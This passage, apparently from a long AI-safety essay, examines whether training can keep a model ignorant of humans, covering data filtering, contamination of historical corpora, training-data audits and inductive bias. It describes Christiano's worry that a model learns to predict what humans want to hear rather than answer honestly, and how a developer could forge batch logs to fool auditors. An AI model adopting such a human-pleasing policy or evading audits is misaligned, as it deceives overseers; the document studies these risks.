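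*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) looks at whether a particular body of text was in the sample, and finds the strongest evidence in rare tokens. Shuffling the merge order did little to hide this evidence. Removing the rare tokens weakened it but could leave a different trace, because the text then broke into more fragments. The experiments covered only byte-pair encoding and one collection of websites.

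A date-limited model's vocabulary may contain terms from after its cutoff. *SciTBERT* (Gebhart and Funk, 2026), which presents a family of models of scientific text with cutoffs from 2013 to 2025, lists the vocabulary as one of three channels for later knowledge, along with the pretraining text and the citation data used in post-training. Gebhart and Funk trained a new tokenizer for each year. Luo and colleagues also trained their own, with 32,000 entries. Each merge joins two existing entries, which takes fewer than 30 bits to specify. The whole vocabulary can therefore contain less than a million bits of information, or about 120 kilobytes, and most of this must concern the spelling of old English. VaultGemma uses the tokenizer of earlier Google models. *VaultGemma* describes this tokenizer as "non-private", so the formal guarantee does not cover the model's vocabulary of about 256,000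 entries.

Labels and rewards reflect the judgement of whoever gives them, usually both the developer who writes the instructions and the hired raters who apply them. Gebhart and Funk instead took their training signal from scientists and inventors. In post-training, their models learn to treat documents as similar if they are close together in the citation network. Later citations would reveal which papers turned out to matter, so they kept a citation only if both documents dated from the cutoff year or earlier. For AI without human models, Kumar and Garrabrant considered the bigger change of replacing human feedback with an algorithm that does not depend on people. A proof checker would be one candidate, although people would still choose which theorems to set.

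As with Talkie, an AI judge can pass on some of what it learned from other people's text. An AI filter can do the same, even if it only removes material. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), which describes models with a fixed cutoff date, used OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to remove fine-tuning examples that mention real events, real people, dates or popular culture. Most examples survived, but deciding which statements could go out of date takes some knowledge of how things change, and gpt-5-nano learned this from modern text.

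Each decision to keep or drop an example can carry at most one bit. Luo and colleagues kept 287,860 pairs that a language model had approved, so the ceiling on what that model could pass on by its choices is at least 287,860 bits, or about 36 kilobytes. The true amount is surely far smaller, since the model was rating coherence, not selecting for facts about the twentieth century. The questions in these pairs came from a version of TypewriterLM that had learned to write questions from 1,000 examples, whose questions Claude Opus had written. A modern model therefore influenced the larger set without writing any of it. Levine and colleagues hope to use historical models as judges, which would remove the modern judge but pass on anything that had leaked into the historical one.

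Developers often copy a model's architecture from earlier work. Gebhart and Funk used ModernBERT, a design about a decade newer than their earliest cutoff. They describe each of their models as one that a researcher could have built at the end of its cutoff year, given prompt access to the data, which may be true of the text but is not true of the network. The newer design probably makes little difference to what the 2013 model knows about 2014. It could matter more for facts about humans, because engineers keep the designs that work well on human speech, pictures and text, and some networks contain units that respond to faces before any training.

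Tuned settings include the learning rate, which controls how much the algorithm adjusts the weights at each step. Developers choose these settings by scoring trial runs on data, so that data helps determine the choice. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, showed that choosing settings from ordinary training runs can reveal private information. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the leak is modest if every trial run is differentially private. When planning VaultGemma, its developers tried seven learning rates for each configuration and fitted a curve to find the best value. Picking one of the seven directly could carry at most log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits of information. Settings therefore carry little information unless developers tune a great many of them, and copied vocabularies and AI-written examples deserve more of an auditor's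 time.

### Information that a reader can use

The inequality counts every bit that a reader with unlimited time and computing power could extract. No real model has either, so the limit may be much stricter than safety requires. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. Its opening example is a set of encrypted messages from an opponent. In the ordinary sense, the messages hold a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would break the code, but they hold almost no usable information for anyone who cannot break it.

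The definition starts with a set V of prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. Each rule takes the evidence and returns a probability for every possible answer. Applied to weights and facts about humans, the reader's remaining uncertainty is

H_V(F | W) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[W](F) that any rule f in V achieves,

where f[W](F) is the probability that the rule gives to the true answer. Usable information is the reduction in that uncertainty:

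I_V(W → F) = H_V(F) − H_V(F | W),

where H_V(F) is the lowest average that the reader can achieve without seeing the weights. If V contains every possible rule, this is the same as mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure "observer-relative" and also describes a version for single cases. The single-case score can be negative, which means that the predictor would have done better to ignore the evidence. An auditor worried about a rare dossier that disappears in an average would find this version more useful.

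In the sleep example, suppose the time stamps count seconds from an unknown starting point. A reader who can look at only one stamp at a time gets close to zero usable information about sleep. From the same stamps, a reader who can subtract each one from the next sees the daily gap and gets 0.53 bits.

The measure is closer to what the safety arguments need, but it does not obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues show this with RSA encryption. Decrypting a message adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it greatly increases the information a human reader or a language program can use. They argue that deep learning is similar, because a network turns raw input such as pixels into features from which a simple rule can make good predictions.

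This makes the input-side argument much less attractive. Even if a developer shows that current models can extract nothing about humans from a set of data, the next model might, because training on the data is itself a computation that can make hidden information usable. Any claim based on usable information holds only for models no more capable than those in V, so it needs revising whenever models improve. The developer has to choose between a guarantee that covers every possible model but is very hard to meet, and one that is easier to meet but may not hold for later models.

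### Hiding humans on purpose

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered what would happen if developers relied on such ignorance in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). Developers train a model to answer questions and want it to report honestly what it has worked out about the world. But the model could instead learn to predict what a human would say. This "instrumental policy", as Christiano calls it, would score just as well on the answers used for training and may be easier to learn. The proposal is to withhold information about what humans are like, or some details of the training process, so that the model cannot easily predict people and answers honestly instead.

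He grants that a model with no information about humans could not reuse a model of humans to answer questions, but he thinks the environment will inevitably leak some information in practice. Human-made objects, for example, show something of how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. He expects the result to be a policy somewhere between honesty and prediction, which uses whatever the model has learned about humans. He thinks a moderate leak might be fine, though it would make him uncomfortable.

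The training answers cause a different problem, because they are themselves information about people. A model might learn to translate its own picture of the world into the human one and answer from that. Hiding information elsewhere would not prevent this, because the answers already contain enough to infer how humans see the world, and the developer cannot train the model without them. A model that only proves theorems for an automatic checker would avoid this problem, but one that answers people's questions would not.

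His broadest objection is that the plan relies on "security through obscurity", a phrase from computer security for systems that are safe only while attackers do not know how they work. The developer would have to keep a fixed set of facts hidden from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. He was more hopeful about adding more AI systems to the training process to make it too complex for the model to predict. He compared this to hiding a secret key, or to giving the defender a computational advantage. This is a claim about usable information, since it assumes only that the model lacks the computing power to predict the process. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood humans well. But he accepted that hiding information defeats some of his own arguments that the problem is hard, and said he might return to the idea if other approaches failed.

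A comment under the post considers whether developers could measure their success with a game in which an adversary, a second program, tries to extract facts about humans from the model's internal computation while the model is trained to prevent this. The game works only if the adversary does not already know the facts. In theory, mutual information deals with this by treating the facts as a random quantity that the adversary has not observed, but nobody can run training many times in worlds where humans are different. If the adversary has to learn about humans to probe the model well, its answers may come from its own knowledge. The model may also learn the facts but store them in a form that an adversary with little time or computing power cannot extract.

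An experiment by Xu and colleagues supports the last of these worries, although it concerned fairness. They tested several established methods for processing records about people so that a neural network cannot recover a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender. On three standard datasets, the methods worked well against the kind of network they had trained against, but other kinds could often still recover the attribute. A developer who trains a model until one adversarial network can extract nothing about humans from it is therefore again relying on a test's failure to find knowledge, and another network may succeed.

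## Checking that humans were really left out of the data

The argument from training data assumes that the data held nothing about the excluded subject. No one can read billions of words of training text, so developers rely on filters. They have used them to keep out foreign languages, medicine and everything after a chosen date. In each case, researchers have measured what the filter missed or what a model still learned.

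### French in an English corpus

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, about 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages, after removing pages in other languages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested whether the model could translate anyway. They showed it some English sentences paired with French versions, then gave it a new sentence to translate. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one, from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual list. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, better than several systems designed to learn translation without paired sentences, though the best such system scored 33.5.

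The result surprised Radford and colleagues, who then ran a language detector over WebText. It found 10 megabytes of French, which is 0.025% of the corpus but roughly as much text as twenty novels. Some of the French came with a translation. One page quoted an old patent notice, "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement", and explained what it meant. Such a page counts as English, so a filter that classifies whole pages will keep it.

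Other "English" corpora have the same problem. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over five widely used corpora and part of a sixth. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. One of the six, C4, still contained foreign text after its makers had filtered it with a different classifier. Wikipedia, which is maintained by human editors, had a smaller share of foreign text than the corpora collected automatically from the web. The estimates are rough because the classifier also labeled some English text as foreign. Of 200 lines it labeled foreign in a corpus of stories, 55 were ordinary English.

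Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested models trained on these corpora in about fifty languages, for example by checking how well the models' internal activity distinguished nouns from verbs. Foreign text made up 0.78% of RoBERTa's training data, and the larger version of RoBERTa did better in languages that had leaked more (a rank correlation of 0.67). Its performance correlated less with how closely a language's grammar resembled that of English (0.30). For T5, the correlation with leaked text was only 0.13. They attributed this partly to T5's tokenizer, which replaces unrecognised characters with a placeholder, so some of the leaked text never reached the model in readable form.

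These correlations don't prove that the leaked text caused the ability. A better test is to remove the text and train again. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) did this in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, using smaller versions of Google's language model PaLM, with one billion and eight billion weights. PaLM was multilingual by design, and although its developers had not deliberately given it translations, its training data contained more than 30 million pairs of matching sentences, covering English and 44 other languages, in 0.34% of the passages. The researchers removed more and more foreign-language material, replacing it with other text to keep the total amount the same. The table gives average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt.

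| Training data | One billion weights | Eight billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No passages with translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No passages that mix languages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| No passages identified as containing another language | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Passages with translations were only 0.5% of the training examples, yet removing them cut the smaller model's score by more than half. It hardly affected the larger model's. After the last step, which left only passages the software had identified as English, the larger model kept 72% of its score, while the smaller model kept 9%. Briakou and colleagues found that this remaining ability was confined to languages written in the Latin alphabet. They suggest that the larger model made better use of foreign text the software had missed and of similarities between the languages. A filter that keeps a subject from one model may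 therefore fail to keep it from a model eight times the size.

### How later facts get into an old corpus

A cutoff date should be easier to enforce than a language, because most documents have a date. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, all supposedly published before 1931. Levine and colleagues described such models as "contamination-free by construction", meaning that a model trained only on texts from before 1931 cannot have memorised the answers to a modern programming benchmark. Yet their models know about Roosevelt's presidency and the Second World War, which shows that later texts got into the training data. Levine and colleagues had tried to filter out such texts with a classifier that judged whole documents by looking for short sequences of words that did not belong to the period,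 and they admit that it was imperfect.

A text's recorded date is often wrong, or is the date of something else. TypewriterLM's corpus has 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard Library's collections. Luo and colleagues filtered these books by the main date in the catalogue. For an ordinary book, that is the year of printing, but for a journal or an annual report it can be the year the series began. The filter can therefore accept a volume printed in 1970 as a text from 1789.

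They discovered this by working backwards from answers the model should not have been able to give. TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and they found a likely source in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version of the model explained the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The likely source was a passage in the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789. The passage also mentions fair housing legislation, so it probably dates from 1968 or later. They have not found a source for a third answer, about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

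Even the Czechoslovak case is not fully explained. The passage they found dates the republic to 18 October, but the model gave 27 November. Either the model garbled the date or its training data also mentioned the republic somewhere else. This kind of tracing can also find only contamination that has already appeared in an answer, so it shares the weaknesses of the argument based on the model's outputs.

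Old documents can also contain newer text. Levine and colleagues mention introductions and footnotes that editors added later. Libraries add stamps, catalogue numbers and notes about donors, and scanning projects add notices. Luo and colleagues report that TimeCapsuleLLM, whose texts end in 1875, sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". For their own corpus, they wrote rules to delete library stamps, web addresses, publishers' details and editors' credits. Such rules work on additions that follow a pattern, but they would probably miss a scholar's footnote in ordinary prose, which is likely to contain more historical information than a stamp.

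Another source of contamination is transcription. All the text from 1930 had to be copied from paper, usually by optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of pages into text. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional OCR output reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions, because conventional OCR makes so many errors. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software, built on models that handle both images and text, is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts, so even a correctly dated old book can produce contaminated training text. They are now building their own OCR software for historical text.

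A developer building a corpus free of humans would run the same risk when repairing or translating text, because the best tools for these jobs were trained on human writing.

### Answers made only of old words

Contamination can also enter in post-training, as it may have done when Claude judged Talkie's answers. Asking a modern model to write in an old style does not solve this, according to Luo and colleagues, because its choice of words would still be modern even if it mentioned no modern facts. They therefore restricted which words TypewriterLM's training answers could contain. Let p be a passage from before 1913, V(p) the set of words in it, and A a short list of common words such as "the", "this" and "thou". A program accepted an answer y only if

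every word of y is in V(p) ∪ A,

that is, in the passage or on the list. Numbers also had to appear in the passage. The program allowed small differences, such as a changed word ending or a word that the scanner had split in two, and rejected everything else.

The rule is an allowlist, which names what may come in, so it keeps out even modern words that nobody thought of. Talkie's classifier is a blocklist, which lets in anything its makers forgot to exclude. The allowlist seems to have done little harm to the quality of TypewriterLM's answers. When a modern model compared answers to 376 questions, it picked those of one version of TypewriterLM over those of GPT-1900 in 46.5% of cases, even though GPT-1900 had learned from answers that modern models wrote freely.

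Still, a rule about the words in an answer does not control the answer's meaning. Suppose a passage about glaciers contains "continents", "move" and "slowly". The rule would allow the answer "The continents move slowly", which most geologists in 1913 would have rejected. It would also allow any answer copied from a misdated volume. It applies only to the answers, not to the questions that Claude wrote. Luo and colleagues trained their own tokenizer on the same corpus, so misdated volumes could affect its vocabulary too.

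### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that judges whole documents must either throw away an old novel with a modern introduction or keep both. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering individual tokens instead. As a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they tried to keep medicine out of language models while leaving in related subjects such as biology. One of the texts they used is about growing vegetables in water instead of soil, and mentions E. coli and salmonella in a single sentence. A token-level filter can remove the few medical tokens and keep the rest.

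Their classifier gave each token a probability of being medical. To train it, they first labelled a sample of text automatically, using patterns in another model's internal activity that respond to medical subjects. The classifier reads the words on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of using the labels:

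- In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but training does not adjust the weights to predict them.
- In removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never sees it.

Loss masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about the medical words because they remain in its input. Removing the words prevents this but leaves gaps in the sentences.

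They measured the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, removal left the model predicting medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For filtering whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two multiple-choice medical exams. On other subjects they did about as well as unfiltered ones, apart from a slight loss in biology.

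Retraining also provides evidence that the knowledge was missing and not merely hidden. Rathi and Radford compared removal with RMU, one of the unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested, by measuring how much retraining on medical text restored the knowledge. The largest model treated with RMU caught up with an unfiltered model after retraining on a thirteenth as much text as the model trained with removal needed.

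The filter became more effective as the models grew, which seems to contradict what Briakou and colleagues found for translation. The results differ partly because one study compares amounts of computation and the other compares scores. The subjects also differ, since a model can work out some French from its resemblance to English but can't work out the dose of a drug from text about computers. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in larger models, which might learn dangerous skills from the few examples that get past the filter. Facts about humans seem more like French than like drug doses, because so much other text contains hints about them.

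The classifier disagreed with the automatic labels about 11% of the time. When Rathi and Radford added errors, even small increases made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing every token that looks even slightly suspicious, but this also removes more permitted text, and it made the models worse at everything. The classifier looks for tokens about medicine, but some tokens about other subjects may also improve a model's medical ability.

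Filtering also left a trace in the models. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell medical tokens from others, and these worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, though they were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models could not make use of the medical words, but their internal activity still differed between those words and the rest. A model trained this way on text without humans might be unable to predict people and still recognise which questions concern the missing subject. Removing the text could make this worse, because the model would meet placeholders in the middle of thousands of sentences. It might learn that something removes material from its text, which is close to knowing that someone built it.

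### What an outsider can check

Luo and colleagues have published their corpus along with their models, so anyone can look for contamination. An auditor who reads 10,000 randomly chosen documents and finds no contamination can be 95% confident that less than about 0.03% of the documents are contaminated. Even that little could teach a model something about humans, since GPT-2 learned some French from WebText, in which only 0.025% of the text was French. A computer search covers the whole corpus but finds only what the auditor thinks to search for.

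The auditor must also trust that this corpus, and nothing else, produced the weights. The weights alone cannot settle this, as Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022). Developers usually train a model in many small steps, each using a small batch of examples:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the batch),

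where η is the learning rate and the gradient of an example says how the error on it changes as each weight changes. Each step depends only on the average, and different batches can have the same average.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, which is its guess at a person's height in centimetres. If the error on a height x is ½(w − x)², the gradient is w − x. A batch with heights of 160 and 180 has an average gradient of w − 170, and so does a batch with 165 and 175. A developer who promised to leave out the person who is 180 cm tall, but trained on the first batch anyway, could show the auditor a log listing the second, because training on either batch gives exactly the same weight.

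Thudi and colleagues did something similar with neural networks. They took a batch that contained an excluded example and searched for a batch without it that would change the weights in almost the same way. They concluded that even a record of how the weights changed during training cannot formally prove that a particular example was absent. A developer can show at most that it followed a particular procedure, and only if it designed that procedure so that outsiders could inspect it.

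A forged log can do harm even if permitted data could have produced exactly the same weights, because the choice of batches can carry information about the excluded examples. If the forger picks the best of 1,000 possible batches at every step, each choice can carry up to log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. Over 100,000 steps, that adds up to as much as a million bits, even though every batch in the log contains only permitted data. A provenance record therefore has to show how the developer chose the order of the data, as well as what the data were.

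Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, who also worked on Talkie, proposed a way to check such records in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They use the name "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider which data produced a set of weights. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer commits to a random seed, and so to the order of the data, in a way that stops it from choosing a convenient seed later.
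2. During training, it saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints, and keeps the data and the code.
3. The outsider picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the result with the weights the developer saved.
4. The outsider also checks whether each checkpoint predicts the data from the interval just before it unusually well. Models do this for a while with text they have recently seen, so a missing effect suggests that the log lists data the model never saw.

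The fixed seed prevents most of the deception that forged batches would allow, provided that the developer finalizes the data before learning the seed.

Repeating the whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the outsider can repeat only a sample of its intervals. If a developer falsified 100 of 1,000 intervals, an outsider who repeats 50 at random has a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 5%. The results also won't match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. The outsider must therefore accept small differences, which might hide the effect of a small amount of extra data. Companies may also refuse to show anyone their data and weights, which they usually regard as trade secrets.

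Most importantly, such a proof establishes only which data went in, not what they contained. It guards against dishonest developers, but contamination mostly happens to honest ones. Luo and colleagues, for example, could have passed this audit with a perfect score while their corpus included a *Journal of the House* from the wrong century, because they believed it came from the right one.

### Why a date is easier to filter than humans

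A library can establish a book's printing date without knowing what the book is about. If the date is right and nobody has added anything to the book, it cannot describe later events. But a printing date cannot show that a book contains no information about humans, because every book in the Harvard collection carries information about the people who wrote it, whatever its subject.

Text about humans is also harder to detect by vocabulary than text written after a cutoff date. A classifier can catch later text by looking for out-of-place words, since a document that mentions television probably doesn't date from 1850. A classifier for text about humans would have to flag words and phrases as ordinary as "o'clock", "handle", "breakfast" and "easy to read". Rathi and Radford could filter out medicine and lose only a little biology, but nearly every subject people write about borders on humans,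 so filtering out humans would remove much more of the other subjects.

Contamination also depends on how much of the corpus a developer wants to exclude. If a filter catches 99% of forbidden text and removes nothing else, a corpus that is 1% forbidden will be about 0.01% contaminated after filtering. If 90% is forbidden, which seems a low estimate of the human content of ordinary web text, the filter leaves the permitted 10% of the original corpus plus the 0.9% it missed, so the filtered corpus will be about 8% contaminated. To reduce that 8% to 0.025%, the share of French in WebText, the filter could miss no more than one forbidden document in 36,000.

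This is a reason not to build the dataset by removing things from human text. A developer could instead start from nothing and add only data whose origin is fully known, such as the output of a physics simulator or the proofs found by a theorem-proving program. This would be an allowlist like the one for TypewriterLM's answers, but applied to whole sources of data, and it is close to the virtual world that Kumar and Garrabrant suggested. The resulting model would lack most of what makes language models useful, but an auditor would only have to examine a few programs of perhaps a hundred thousand lines, which a team of people can read.

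## Knowledge that comes from the design of the learner

Suppose a developer builds a dataset this way from the output of a physics simulator whose code auditors have read. The training data then contain almost nothing about humans, but the input-side argument still depends on its second premise, that no other channel carried knowledge about humans into the model. The developer can close some channels, such as human ratings and a copied tokenizer, but people still have to choose the learner's design, which is another possible channel.

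### No learner works from data alone

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others before it has seen any data. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, as Gordon and desJardins quote him. Riddle (1998), in lecture notes on machine learning, gives a formal version. Let L be a learner, D its training examples, x a new case and L(x, D) the answer it gives. The inductive bias of L is any minimal set of assertions B such that, for every x and D,

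(B ∧ D ∧ x) ⊢ L(x, D),

which means that the learner's answer follows by logic from the assertions, the examples and the new case taken together. B lists the assumptions that would turn the learner's guess into a valid deduction. A developer who claims that a model knows nothing about humans therefore has to ask whether anything in B concerns humans.

A small example shows why B cannot be empty. Imagine objects that are large or small, red or blue, and heavy or light, which makes eight kinds. A machine accepts some kinds and rejects others, and a learner has to work out which. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. After the learner has seen what the machine does with five kinds, eight rules still fit. For each of the three remaining kinds, four of these rules accept it and four reject it, so a learner that relies only on consistency with the examples has no grounds for predicting what the machine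 will do.

A learner that prefers rules about a single property has grounds for predicting the results for the three kinds it has not seen. If all five observed results fit "the machine accepts red things", no other single-property rule fits them, so the learner can use that rule. Picking one rule out of 256 takes eight bits of information, of which the examples supplied five and the preference for single-property rules supplied three.

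The examples don't show that this preference is right. According to David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996, every learner gets half of the unseen kinds right when averaged over all 256 rules, whatever its bias. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus concludes from the theorem that every learner must have some built-in algorithm. He treats what any mind can do as a function of its built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A model's knowledge therefore never depends on its data alone, which is why the limit on what the weights can hold included the design as well as the data.

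Unlike the real world, the theorem gives every rule equal weight. A bias that helps on many tasks does so because it fits something they have in common, which may have nothing to do with people. Convolution, for example, applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, which builds in the assumption that a thing looks the same wherever it appears, whether it is a pebble or a person. A bias would be worrying if it fit only because humans made the data or appear in them. Researchers have looked for something like this in networks that respond to faces.

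### A network trained without faces

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, tested whether a network must train on faces to become good at recognising them. They used AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. It is usually trained on 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. A face-detection program screened the photographs, and two people then checked them separately. The researchers removed a picture if either person saw the face of a human or another primate, even upside down or incomplete, or any human-like artwork, cartoon or artefact. They also dropped every category with fewer than 640 pictures remaining. This left 662,619 photographs in 736 categories, about half of the original set.

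The researchers trained one AlexNet on the remaining pictures and compared it with an ordinary AlexNet. To test what each had learned, they replaced the fully connected layers with a new classifier that took the activity of the fifth convolutional layer as input. They trained one version to sort pictures into 204 object categories and one face category, using 70 pictures from each category, and another to match pictures to 133 people, using 250 pictures of each person.

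They also looked for face-selective channels, where a channel is the output of one filter over the whole picture. A channel counted as face-selective if its average response was higher for faces than for any of the 204 kinds of object, and the difference between faces and the next-highest kind was statistically significant.

| Measure | Trained without faces | Ordinary AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Faces correctly classified as faces | 86.5% | 93.9% |
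| Pictures matched to the right person (chance: 0.75%) | 69.3% | 65.9% |
| Face-selective channels, out of 256 | 2 | 4 |
| Average response to faces, divided by response to the runner-up | 1.29 | 3.63 |
| Stronger response to upright than to inverted faces | No | Yes |

Xu and colleagues trained five more face-deprived copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights, and each had one or two face-selective channels. They also repeated the recognition tests with a newer design, ResNet-18, and got similar results. They conclude that a network can develop a face module from general visual experience, although the one they found was weaker and treated faces more like other objects.

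"Face module" is a generous term for one or two channels. The test had 205 categories, so if the category each channel responded to most strongly were random, about 1.2 of the 256 channels would respond most strongly to faces. Chance alone probably does not explain the result, because the statistical test also required a clear lead over the runner-up, which many chance results would lack. But a response 1.29 times as strong as that to another object is a slight preference, and the network presumably had similar preferences for many things it had never trained on.

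The face-deprived network was also trained on pictures that probably contained many of the parts and arrangements that make up a face. The removal rule covered the faces of humans and other primates, but not the faces of other animals, or human bodies, hands or clothes. ImageNet has more than a hundred categories for dog breeds, and a dog's face also has two eyes above a nose and a mouth. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network assembled its response to faces from features it had learned for other objects.

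The network also had help after training, because the classifiers that produced the first two rows of the table were trained on faces. The one that told 133 people apart learned from 33,250 labelled portraits, and its first layer alone had about 177 million adjustable weights. Its score shows that the network's features were useful for learning faces, not that the network already knew them. This is still a problem for anyone who wants a model to stay ignorant in use, because a network with no human faces in its training data could learn to tell people apart as well as an ordinary one once it had examples.

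### A network with no training at all

Xu and colleagues describe networks like AlexNet as having no predisposition towards particular modules. If so, everything in their table came from the remaining pictures and the later classifiers. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, tested the design by itself by filling AlexNet's convolutional layers with random numbers and leaving them untrained.

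They showed 100 such networks grey pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, with brightness, contrast, size and position matched across the categories. They counted units, which are smaller than channels. A unit is one filter at one position in the picture, and the last convolutional layer has 43,264 of them. A unit was face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to every other category. On average, the networks had 250 face-selective units in that layer, about 0.6% of its units. The significance threshold was one in a thousand, so if the units had responded alike to all categories, chance would have produced at most about 43 face-selective units.

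Several controls support the finding:

- The units responded less to scrambled faces, and to blurred textures made from faces, than to whole ones, so eyes or skin alone do not explain the response.
- They also responded more strongly to faces from four sets of pictures that the researchers had not used to find them.
- Changing the spread of the random weights, from a twentieth of the usual value to twice that value, made little difference.

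A simple classifier trained on a few dozen labelled pictures could use the responses of these units to tell faces from other things, but a classifier that used units selective for the other objects did about as well.

The design therefore produces a response to faces before any training. But the same networks also had units selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Baek and colleagues found more selective units for categories whose pictures formed tighter clusters in the network's responses (a correlation of 0.585). They think that objects with a simple, distinctive layout are more likely to produce such units, and that faces are such objects. On this account, the assertion in B is something like "simple arrangements of light and dark patches are worth telling apart", which is not about humans.

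The earlier argument about information leads to the same conclusion. The weights came from a random number generator, so they can hold no information about faces beyond whatever the choice of AlexNet carries. Someone who had never seen a face could study all 43,264 units without discovering which ones respond to faces. She could calculate the pattern that excites each unit most, but she would not know which of these thousands of patterns match anything real. The researchers found the face units only because they had 200 photographs of faces to show the network. "Face-selective" describes how a unit responds to pictures that someone else has already sorted.

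Telling faces from chairs is also much easier than recognizing a face's expression or identity. *Challenging the Classical View* tested whether a classifier could learn to label expressions and identities from the features of another untrained network, when the test pictures showed the faces from a new angle. Accuracy on expressions was between 15.5% and 16.5% at every layer tested, which is close to chance, and accuracy on identities was between 6% and 14%. Random weights would not help a model tell whether a reviewer was suspicious.

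Baek and colleagues also trained their networks on three sets of pictures. Training on 500 categories without recognisable faces made the face-selective units less selective than they had been before training, and made the networks worse at detecting faces. Adding a category of faces to the full set of pictures had the opposite effect. The untrained networks responded more to upright than to inverted faces, but Xu's face-deprived network did not, perhaps because training on other objects had removed the difference. The comparison is loose because one study counted units and the other counted channels. But if the pattern holds, a developer who trains on human-free data has some reason to expect the design's contribution to fade during training. Brains may differ from networks in how much experience they need, but *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes monkeys that were raised without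 seeing faces and also lacked face regions.

### A Go program that trained on no human games

Image networks train on photographs that people took. Board games allow a cleaner separation, because a program can produce its own training data by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned this way. It began with random weights and random moves. In each position, a search guided by the network explored possible continuations and chose a move. The researchers then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of the game, which made later searches stronger.

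After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had a similar design but also used human games and hand-made features. DeepMind (2017) announced that AlphaGo Zero was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

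Marcus disputes this. He points out that most of the paper's seventeen authors knew Go well and that one of them, Fan Hui, had been European champion four times. The programmers also supplied the rules, the shape of the board, the search procedure and convolutional layers set up for Go. They added a sampling method that used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the meaning of a Go position. When DeepMind built AlphaZero, a more general program that plays Go, chess and shogi, it left this method out for chess, where rotation changes the position. Marcus takes that decision as further evidence that the programmers used human knowledge.

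A measurement by Silver and colleagues supports him. They trained four network designs on one fixed set of games from AlphaGo Zero's self-play. The designs differed only in whether they used an older or newer type of layer, and whether they used one network for both choosing moves and judging positions or a separate network for each. Changing the layers raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points, and combining the networks added about another 600. A player with a 600-point advantage should win about 97% of games. Because the data were identical, these differences in strength came from design choices that people had made.

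Marcus has less evidence for his strongest claim, that AlphaGo Zero succeeded partly because of its extra built-in structure. He compares it with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which had no search procedure or built-in rules, and supposes that the Atari program would have failed at Go, but he had no test of this to cite. He is clearly right, though, that "without human knowledge" overstates the case. "Without human games" would be more accurate.

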